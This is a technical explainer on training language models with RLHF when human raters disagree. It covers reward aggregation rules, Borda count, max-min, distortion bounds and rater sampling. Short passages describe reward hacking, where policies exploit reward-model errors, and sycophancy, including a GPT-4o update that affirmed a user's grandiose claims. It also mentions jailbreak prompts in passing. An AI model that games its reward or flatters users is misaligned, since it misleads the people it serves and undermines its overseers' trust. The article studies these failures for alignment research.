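# Conditioning on the user, sampling raters or optimizing an aggregate: training language models when raters disagree

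## Raters who disagree and three ways to train on their rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on the judgements of people, called raters, who assess its answers. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to specify in a rule, such as tone, helpfulness or the right amount of detail. RLHF usually gives each answer a single score, but raters often disagree, so one answer can have as many scores as there are kinds of rater. Developers can train on these scores in three main ways: tell the model something about the user and train it to suit that user, let a randomly drawn kind of rater score each answer, or combine all the scores into one by a fixed rule.

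### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. The first trains a raw text predictor to answer questions by imitating good answers. In the second, raters compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. In the third, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

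Developers ask for comparisons because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of answers from many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Raters can also be models. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe using an earlier model as the rater for part of the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The earlier model judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. The researchers averaged the four judgements, discarded pairs without a clear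 winner and kept 66,000 pairs.

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 10 to every answer's reward would not change any prediction. A reward of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparisons alone cannot determine where one rater's zero lies relative to another's.

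The model in training is called the policy. It is a rule, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, that gives each possible answer a probability for each prompt. The third step looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model it started from. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy often gives answers that the starting model would almost never give. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

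Without that penalty, the policy would exploit the reward model's mistakes, because the reward model is only a proxy for what raters think. Lambert describes policies that kept gaining reward while their answers degenerated into repeated text or stray characters. Guo and colleagues limited the problem by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step reinforcement-learning stage, because training on them for longer risked what they call reward hacking.

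The objective has an exact solution, which makes the role of $\beta$ easy to see:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 1 point higher, the trained policy is about 2.7 times as likely to give the higher-reward answer when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a small mistake in reconciling raters who disagree can therefore cause a large shift in the policy's answers.

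In practice an algorithm approaches this solution by many small updates. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy produces several rollouts, which are answers (or whole conversations) that training will score. Together they form an answer group of size $G$, and GRPO gives each one a relative advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

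If four answers score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely. There is a limit on how far one update can move the policy, and the KL penalty still applies. Guo and colleagues used groups of 16 answers. Older methods train an additional model to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO doesn't need one because it uses the group's mean.

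Dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages when the answers in a group barely differ in reward, so trivial differences can count as much as serious ones. Lambert discusses a variant that leaves the division out. Another problem arises only when raters disagree. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) note in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that the formula treats all rewards in an answer group as coming from one set of preferences. If a generous rater scores one answer and a strict rater scores the next, part of the advantage comes from the difference between the raters.

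### Error, taste and the cases in between

Halpern and colleagues describe the standard practice of treating conflicting judgements as noisy readings of one true score. This assumption is sometimes correct. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for people who had rated the same exchange more than once. One of them rated an exchange of "Hello" and the model's stock greeting three times, scoring it 10, 50 and 100. No taste or value explains that spread, so a developer who fitted a personal reward function to these scores would be fitting it to noise.

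Other disagreements would remain however much care was taken. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of answers that several people had compared. In one pair, the question was whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer went through the factors to consider in 356 words, the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person, and the raters disagreed about which was better. Someone who wants help thinking the choice through and someone who wants a quick reply can both be right about which answer suits them, so averaging over more raters would not reveal a correct length.

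We don't yet know how much of the disagreement is of each kind. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2. They judged that style, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements. But they did so by reading the answers and looking for a plausible reason, so they could not check whether the same raters would choose the same way a month later. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 cases in PRISM where one person had rated near-identical exchanges. In about 20% of them, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 44 of these clashes in which the exchange was exactly the same, and attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference and 14 to the rater making one up on the spot. That sample is small and contains only people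 who had already contradicted themselves, so it is weak evidence about raters in general.

Raters' errors don't necessarily cancel out either. In a second dataset, of harm ratings for prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

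Raters may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If each rater applies their own definition consistently, the disagreement looks just like a difference in taste. A clearer question would fix this, whereas personalizing the model would preserve the misunderstanding. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, makes the practical distinction between systematic and random variation, since a model can learn only the systematic part.

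Zhang and colleagues trained several ordinary reward models and found that they favoured one answer in a pair about as decisively when raters split as when raters agreed, even after training on every individual judgement instead of the majority's. A policy that trains on such a model's rewards has no way to learn that the question was contested.

### One population, three training objectives

Suppose a developer has dealt with the error and lasting differences remain. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes such a population as a set of types, where each type is a set of raters who share roughly the same reward function. Let $z$ be the type, $r_z(x,y)$ its reward function and $p(z)$ its share of the population. Even if each type follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, their pooled choices generally do not follow it for any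 single reward function. Fitting one reward to everybody's comparisons therefore merges the types' differing preferences as well as filtering out noise.

The first approach gives the policy user context. That is whatever the developer tells it about the user or it works out for itself: stated preferences, a profile, past chats, a group label or a learned code. Suppose for now that the context identifies the type correctly, so that $z$ can stand for both. The policy then sees $z$ along with the prompt, and $r_z$ scores its answer:

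$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)}[r_z(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This produces a steerable policy, which changes its answers with the context. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, $z$ is a code inferred from a few of the user's choices between answers. Unlike adding a profile to the prompt of a finished model, training on $z$ changes the reward along with the profile, so the policy learns which answers suit each value of $z$.

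In the second approach, rater sampling, the policy sees only the prompt. Training draws a type at random for each score and does not reveal which:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r_z(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The only change in the reward term is that $\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)$ has become $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$. The policy now has the same distribution of answers for every type, so an answer that one type likes and another dislikes scores high on some draws and low on others. Over many draws, training on these rewards comes close to optimizing the mean reward.

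The third approach computes a population aggregate before it scores anything. A fixed rule $f$ turns the rewards of all $K$ types into one number:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f\big(r_1(x,y),\dots,r_K(x,y)\big)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The aggregation rule may be the mean, weighted by each rater type's share, or the minimum, which protects the type that likes the answer least. Ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons also aggregates implicitly, by a rule close to the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn alternatives, averaged over raters.

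After deployment, a steerable policy needs user context in every conversation, whereas the other two approaches need information about rater types only during training. Shirali and colleagues give two reasons for accepting a single policy: the developer may be unable to tell which type a user belongs to, and on some questions a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety may matter more than individual preference.

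Their paper also includes a small example that helps compare the approaches. Three rater types, each a third of the population, judge a short, a medium and a long summary of the same text.

| Rater type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Type A strongly prefers long summaries, type B strongly prefers short ones, and type C mildly prefers medium ones. Shirali and colleagues invented the numbers and put all three types on one scale, which real comparisons alone would not provide. The example is also deliberately harmless, because a policy that gives each reader their preferred length hurts nobody.

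### Four concerns outside the average

A model can please users without serving them well. The plainest case is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or disagreement. Lambert recalls an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, after which the model affirmed a user who reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet". He traces such behaviour to preference data in which being supportive or confident counts for too much and being accurate for too little. If raters enjoy agreement, sycophancy raises the average reward, so a higher average may be a sign that the model has become more sycophantic.

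Stereotyping here means inferring from cues that a person belongs to a group, such as an age bracket or a nationality, and answering them according to assumptions about that group. It is a harmful form of implicit personalization, in which a model changes its answers because of cues about the user that nobody asked it to use. An average rating can hide the harm. Suppose a policy guesses each user's group from their wording and adapts its answer, and 80 users in 100 then like the answer 1 point more while 20 like it 2 points less. The average rises by 0.4, but a fifth of the users get a worse answer because of a generalization about people like them.

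A filter bubble forms when a system keeps giving people material that matches what they already think. Each user sees fewer opposing views, and different groups get diverging accounts of the same question. Reward functions like those above score one rollout at a time, so a reader could give every answer in a year of conversations the top score while the range of views they see keeps shrinking.

People give up some privacy when a system collects, stores or infers personal data about them, and they risk having the data leak or be used for another purpose. The reward $r_z(x,y)$ depends on the answer and on the tastes of the type that judges it, but not on how the system learned $z$. A policy that asks one question about preferred length therefore earns the same reward as one that searches two years of stored chats, if both produce the same summary.

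## Optimizing one aggregate for the whole population

To train one policy for everyone, a developer decides whose rewards count and how heavily, chooses a rule for combining them, estimates the rewards, and trains the policy on the combined reward with the usual KL penalty. Developers who run ordinary RLHF usually make the first two decisions implicitly, through their choice of raters and loss function.

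*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when contractors who don't resemble the public supply all the comparisons, the policy optimizes an implicit aggregate of the contractors' preferences instead of society's. A type that makes up 20% of users but 5% of contractors then has a quarter of the influence its share of users would justify. A developer can correct this by reweighting the comparisons, but only after finding out which type each rater belongs to.

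### One example under three rules

Even with the right weights, the rule for combining scores can change which answer ranks first. In the summary example, type A gives the long summary 4 points, type B gives the short summary 4 points, and all three types give the medium summary 1 point. Every other score is 0.

| Rule | Short | Medium | Long | Medium summaries after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
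| Mean reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 2% |
| Borda count | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% | 36% |
| Minimum reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that the starting model writes each length equally often and that $\beta = 0.1$.

When the aggregate is the mean, short and long summaries each score (0 + 4 + 0)/3 = 4/3, and medium ones score 1. The trained policy therefore almost always writes short or long summaries, in equal numbers. Types A and B each average about 2 points, and type C averages close to 0.

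Under the Bradley-Terry formula, types A and C pick medium over short 73% of the time, and type B does so 5% of the time. The average is 50.3%, and it is the same for medium against long. Short and long each beat the other half the time, so medium narrowly wins the Borda count. A reward model fitted to these choices scores medium only 0.013 points above the other two, and the policy barely changes.

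The third rule, max-min, maximizes the lowest reward that any type receives. Medium wins because every other length gives at least one type 0 points. A developer can take the minimum for each answer separately, as here, or first average each type's reward over everything the policy writes and then take the minimum of those averages. The two versions can lead to different policies. Without type C, the policy would still write medium answers under the first version, giving A and B 1 point each. Under the second, it would alternate between short and long answers, giving each of them 2 points on average.

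### Why reward models rank by Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everybody's comparisons yields the Borda count. Few developers choose this rule deliberately. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's type.

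Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the share of the population's choices that favour $y$ over $y'$. Fitting the reward model means adjusting each answer's reward until no small change improves the fit. At that point, every answer satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

where $y'$ is a randomly drawn alternative. The right-hand side is the Borda count of $y$. The left-hand side is the win rate that the model predicts for $y$, and it rises whenever $r(y)$ rises. An answer therefore has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

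Win rates don't preserve the mean reward because $\sigma$ flattens out at large reward differences. A rater who prefers an answer by 3 points already picks it 95% of the time, so a 10-point preference can add little more to its win rate. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which every rater scores the first answer 0.5. The second answer gets 1 from 90% of raters and −10 from the other 10%, who find it offensive. The first answer has the higher mean, 0.5 to −0.1, but the second wins 56% of comparisons and would still win 56% if the minority scored it even lower.

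Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but may deprive poorer students of their best chance of affording college.

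Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters gave numerical scores instead, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the mean. But the scores would have to be comparable across raters, and some people in PRISM did not score even the same exchange consistently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that the Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport. A type A rater who wants long summaries could claim to prefer short ones to medium ones, because medium is the stronger rival to long.

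One argument for the Borda count is that it tends to pick compromises that no large group strongly objects to, because it rewards breadth of acceptability over depth of support, as Halpern and colleagues describe it. Critics say it favours bland answers. Many developers also replace individual choices with the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues identify this practice with another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the summary example, this would turn medium's 50.3% edge into two outright wins.

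The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models compute every score from shared parameters, so even the simplest guarantee can fail. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem showing that a reward model linear in fixed features of the answers can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

### When the choice of alternatives decides the winner

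An answer's Borda count depends on what raters compare it with. Shirali and colleagues construct an example with two equally common types and three answers.

| Rater type | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The mean favours answer 2, which also beats answer 1 head to head, though with only 50.2% of choices. But answer 1 beats answer 3 57% of the time, while answer 2 does so only 52% of the time, so answer 1 looks better the more often answer 3 appears in the comparisons. The fitted reward favours answer 2 when answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but favours answer 1 when it makes up 4%. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, and collecting more data with the same mix of answers would only make the result more certain.

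The same thing happens with real opinions. Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, on a four-step scale from "very likely" to "not at all likely". They estimated a reward for each option among Republicans (45% of the sample), Democrats (48%) and everyone else. With all options sampled equally, the Borda count ranked the third option first, although every group ranked it second or third. The weighted mean favoured the fourth, "not at all likely". Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability from some options to others changed the Borda winner.

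They picked that question as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. They also checked 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys and found that a change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 (20%) and the top choice in 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. Most questions were immune, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which ones.

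Language models make the problem worse because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Ten near-copies count as ten opponents, so the number of paraphrases can change the rewards of other answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other sampled answer. Near-copies then split the weight of one region. The result still depends on how the developer defines closeness.

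### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the ranking by mean reward from comparisons without any information about who made them, even with unlimited data.

Suppose a third of raters prefer answer 1 by 4 points and the rest prefer answer 2 by 1.05 points. Under Bradley-Terry, each answer wins half the time, but the mean favours answer 1 by 0.63 points. If the labels on the answers are swapped, each still wins half the time, but the mean favours answer 2. The anonymous data are identical in the two populations, so an algorithm that picks the answer with the higher mean in one must pick the wrong answer in the other. Halpern and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curve in $\sigma$. If the probability of choosing an answer rose linearly with the reward gap, the average win rate would determine the average gap.

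If the developer knows that the same person made two comparisons, the correlation between them shows how much raters differ, and Shirali and colleagues use this to correct the loss function approximately. If one rater of each type labels every pair, the developer can instead use an exact method that trains only on pairs where all types agree. This works because $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t) = e^{t}$. When the types choose independently, the odds that they all pick $y_1$ rather than all pick $y_2$ are therefore $e$ raised to the sum of their reward gaps, which is the mean gap times the number of types.

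In the summary example, all three types prefer medium to short 2.5% of the time and short to medium 6.9% of the time. The unanimous choices therefore favour short by 2.7 to 1. The mean also favours short, while the full data favour medium. The drawback is that 91% of the labelled pairs go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on comparisons and reliably reaches the mean must discard every disagreement.

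The researchers tested the unanimous method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model, on the choices of three simulated types who liked long, short and medium texts. A reward model trained on anonymous choices ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the mean reward, and one trained on unanimous choices ranked 93.9% that way. Because the anonymous model was already so accurate, the impossibility result did little harm in this setting. The researchers also redrew the simulated choices until all three types agreed, which would be too expensive to do with people. They suggest that it would be more practical to train a reward model for each type and average the models' scores. Rater sampling approximates this average.

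### The argument over max-min

Optimizing the mean can leave a group entirely unserved, as happens with type C. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that a single averaged objective systematically serves minority groups worse, and that the objective itself is the cause, whatever the developer intends. The evidence comes from controlled preference data with fixed clusters of raters, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not the size of the effect in deployed systems. Max-min is the most direct response because it maximizes the reward of the worst-off group.

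Shirali and colleagues' other main result counts against max-min. Only an affine rule, meaning a weighted sum of the types' rewards plus a constant, ranks the answers in the same order for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. The proof uses the fact that comparisons don't determine the zero point of each type's rewards. In the summary example, adding 10 to every score from types A and C leaves every comparison unchanged, and the mean still ranks the three lengths in the same order. But type B now has the lowest score for every length, so max-min follows B's preferences alone and switches from medium to short.

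A developer therefore can't carry out max-min using comparisons alone and must decide what counts as equally bad for two people, though this doesn't make max-min unfair. A shared scale might be enough, for example one where 0 means "no use to me", if raters all use it the same way.

Another option is to measure how far each type falls short of its own favourite answer. In the example, a medium summary leaves types A and B 3 points short, while either other length leaves some type 4 points short, so medium has the smallest worst-case shortfall. Adding a constant to one type's scores doesn't change these shortfalls. The affine theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because it covers only rules that use one answer's rewards at a time. Shirali and colleagues mention an existing method that similarly minimizes worst-case regret. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*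 (2026) also holds the policy to a separate benchmark for each group instead of bounding only the largest loss.

Max-min also ignores how many people belong to each type. If type A made up 98% of the population, long summaries would average 3.92 points, but max-min would still choose medium summaries, which would average 1. In practice, it is also sensitive to errors in the estimated rewards. The smallest types usually supply the fewest comparisons, so their rewards are the hardest to estimate, and a single type whose estimated rewards are too low can determine the whole policy.

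A developer who worries about a disadvantaged group can give it an explicit amount of extra weight in a weighted mean, which Shirali and colleagues leave open to policymakers. In the example, type C would need more than half of the total weight for medium to win, assuming A and B shared the rest equally.

Max-min also needs more data than ordinary RLHF collects. With one comparison per rater, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can reveal the mix of rater types under mild conditions, which would let a developer optimize any combination of those types' rewards.

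### Distortion and Nash learning

Anonymous comparisons can't identify the answer with the highest mean. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the chosen answer could be using distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means the policy achieves the best average utility for every population, while a distortion of 5 means users might get only a fifth of it.

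They put every user's utilities between 0 and 1 and let $\eta$ stand for how sharply choices respond to them, so a user prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y_1)-u(y_2))\big)$. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

At $\eta = 10$, where a utility gap of 0.1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, this limit is 5.

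In the construction behind it, about 5% of users get utility 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest, while the other 95% get 0.01 from every ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. At $\eta = 10$, every answer wins half of its comparisons, so the data don't distinguish the special answer from the others. Its average utility, however, is about 0.048, against 0.0095 for each of the others.

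| Method | Distortion with no KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least about $\eta/2$ | at least about $\eta/2$ |
| Nash learning | about $\eta/2$ | about $\eta/2$ |
| Standard RLHF | between about $\eta$ and a multiple of $\eta^2$ | can grow exponentially in $\eta$ |

The entries describe behaviour at large $\eta$. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. It has no reward model. It trains a policy to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

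$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In practice the policy plays against versions of itself, with a KL penalty on both sides. If one answer beats every other head to head, the unpenalized solution always gives that answer. If majorities form a cycle, preferring $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, the unpenalized solution mixes the three. Nash learning doesn't protect the worst-off rater type, because it takes the minimum over rival policies, whereas max-min takes it over rater types.

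Nash learning uses head-to-head win rates, so it isn't affected by how often each pair appeared. In the three-answer example above, it would choose answer 2 however many comparisons involved answer 3. The guarantee applies only to the worst case, so other methods can do better in some cases. In the summary example, Nash learning would choose medium, which narrowly beats both other lengths, and the mean would be a quarter below the best possible.

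The exponential entry for RLHF comes from an example by Gölz and colleagues with three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Nearly all the comparisons involve $c$, but the starting model almost never produces it. The fitted rewards therefore predict comparisons with $c$ well but get the comparison between $a$ and $b$ wrong. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to $c$, so it has to choose between $a$ and $b$, which the reward model compares wrongly. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the starting model itself.

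*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, answers that question by analysing RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme fitted rewards before the policy trains on them. In a representative range of KL penalties, distortion grows roughly as $\eta B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and in the starting model's output. When the frequencies match, RLHF achieves the best possible distortion up to a constant factor. A developer can therefore avoid the exponential failure by asking raters to compare answers drawn from the model that is about to be trained.

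The bound is weaker than the claim in the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the matched case is nearly as useful on average as the best possible model. RLHF comes within a constant factor of a limit that grows with $\eta$, and at $\eta = 10$ that limit still allows a loss of four fifths. These are worst cases over hypothetical populations, and neither paper's guarantee measures how much utility a typical deployed model loses.

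### One answer that covers several views

A policy can answer a contested question by setting out several views instead of choosing one. This aim is called Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) used GRPO to train models to do this in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*.

Fu and colleagues started from ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 social situations, each with perspectives written by a language model and reviewed by people. They removed duplicates and made sure that every situation had at least five distinct perspectives. They then fine-tuned small models on 16,000 examples in a fixed format, a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary, and ran GRPO on 12,000 situations.

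Each rollout's reward has three parts. Coverage, worth up to 1.5, is the share of the reference perspectives that the answer includes. A similarity model pairs the answer's perspectives with the references one to one, so a vague sentence can't earn credit for matching several. If an answer has six perspectives and four of them match different entries in a list of eight, its coverage is one half. Uniqueness, worth up to 0.3, is the share of the answer's perspectives that are distinct from one another. Correct formatting earns up to 0.2.

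A separate model then estimated how far the answers expressed the reference perspectives. Fu and colleagues also ran OP-Bench, an outside test of opinion and policy questions.

| Model | Test situations (0–100) | OP-Bench (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after Overton training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism, which combines several models | 39.2 | 0.389 |
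| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained model had no instruction to give several views. On the outside test, it still outperformed the same model with such an instruction but no longer outperformed GPT-5.4, so part of its original lead over GPT-5.4 probably came from learning what ValuePrism's perspectives look like.

The reward needed all its parts. Removing the uniqueness reward from a smaller model's training hardly changed coverage, but answers kept growing longer as the policy padded its list. Raising the weight on uniqueness to a third of the weight on coverage lowered the coverage score on five-perspective situations from 54.6 to 48.8. Dropping the one-to-one matching lowered it to 39.4.

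This method uses disagreement without aggregating rewards. Every reference perspective counts the same, whether 2% or 60% of people hold it, so whoever writes the list decides which views count. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their list may lean towards majority values. The method suits questions with several defensible answers better than differences in taste, because covering both sides of the summary example would mean giving every reader both a short summary and a long one.

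### Dropping rollouts on which raters split

A wide spread of scores can also indicate that an answer serves one goal at the expense of another. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness without labelling which was which. The predicted spread was wide where the two goals conflicted. Lowering the scores of answers with a wide spread made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help.

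In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) remove contested rollouts from the update. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on medical and scientific questions, with two language models as raters. Both raters score each rollout from 1 to 5 against the same written rubric. If their scores differ by more than a set share of the scale, the algorithm replaces the rollout's reward with the mean reward of the other rollouts in its answer group.

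Suppose the raters agree on scores of 5, 4 and 2 for three answers but disagree on a fourth, giving it a 5 and a 1. Ordinary averaging would give the fourth answer a 3, below the group's mean of 3.5, and training would make it less likely. Replacing its score with the mean of the other three gives it 3.67. Its advantage in GRPO is then zero, so it doesn't push the policy in either direction.

On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the best policy trained with a single rater scored 0.339. Training on the average of two raters, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave 0.307. Dropping the roughly 5% of rollouts on which they differed by more than 30% of the scale raised this to 0.347. The best result, 0.364, came from another pair, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, when the researchers also gave more weight to the rater with the more certain score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level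 science questions, the method scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single rater, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The medical gain depends heavily on the threshold. In trials on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the 30% threshold scored 0.330, but thresholds of 15%, 25% and 35% all scored below the 0.314 achieved with no dropping. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold using part of the benchmark on which they report results, which probably inflates the result, though the same threshold also worked for the second pair of raters.

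Dropping responses that raters disagree on makes sense when the disagreement means that someone made a mistake, as it often does when two raters apply one rubric to a medical answer. It makes less sense when raters differ in taste. In the summary example, types A and B are 4 points apart on every short or long summary, so the filter would discard all of those and keep only the medium ones, which all score 1. With equal scores, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would keep writing the same lengths as the starting model. Liu and colleagues point out a different risk for safety, which is that the filter discards the warning when one rater spots a danger that the other misses.

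## Sampling a rater type for each rollout

In rater sampling, each score comes from one randomly drawn type that the policy can't see. On average, the policy gets the same training signal as it would from the mean of all the types' scores for each answer.

### Why sampling amounts to averaging

Training moves the policy's parameters, written $\theta$, in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. GRPO and similar methods estimate this direction, the gradient, from rollouts. Each rollout contributes its reward times $s(y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. With rater sampling, the average contribution is

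$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r_z(x,y)\,s(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\Big(\sum_z p(z)\,r_z(x,y)\Big)\,s(y)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\bar r(x,y)\,s(y)\big]$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward over all types. The right-hand side is the gradient of the mean reward. The KL penalty doesn't involve $z$, so it stays the same. Sampling makes each update noisier, but it doesn't change what the policy is being trained towards.

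The middle step requires that the policy isn't given $z$ and that the draw doesn't depend on the answer. If raters could skip answers they found tedious, type A might score most of the long summaries, and long summaries would seem more popular than they are.

Rater sampling therefore has the same weaknesses as the mean. It does almost nothing for type C in the summary example, and it needs all types to score on a shared scale. A developer can favour a type by drawing it more often, which has the same effect as giving it more weight in the mean.

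### What the noise costs

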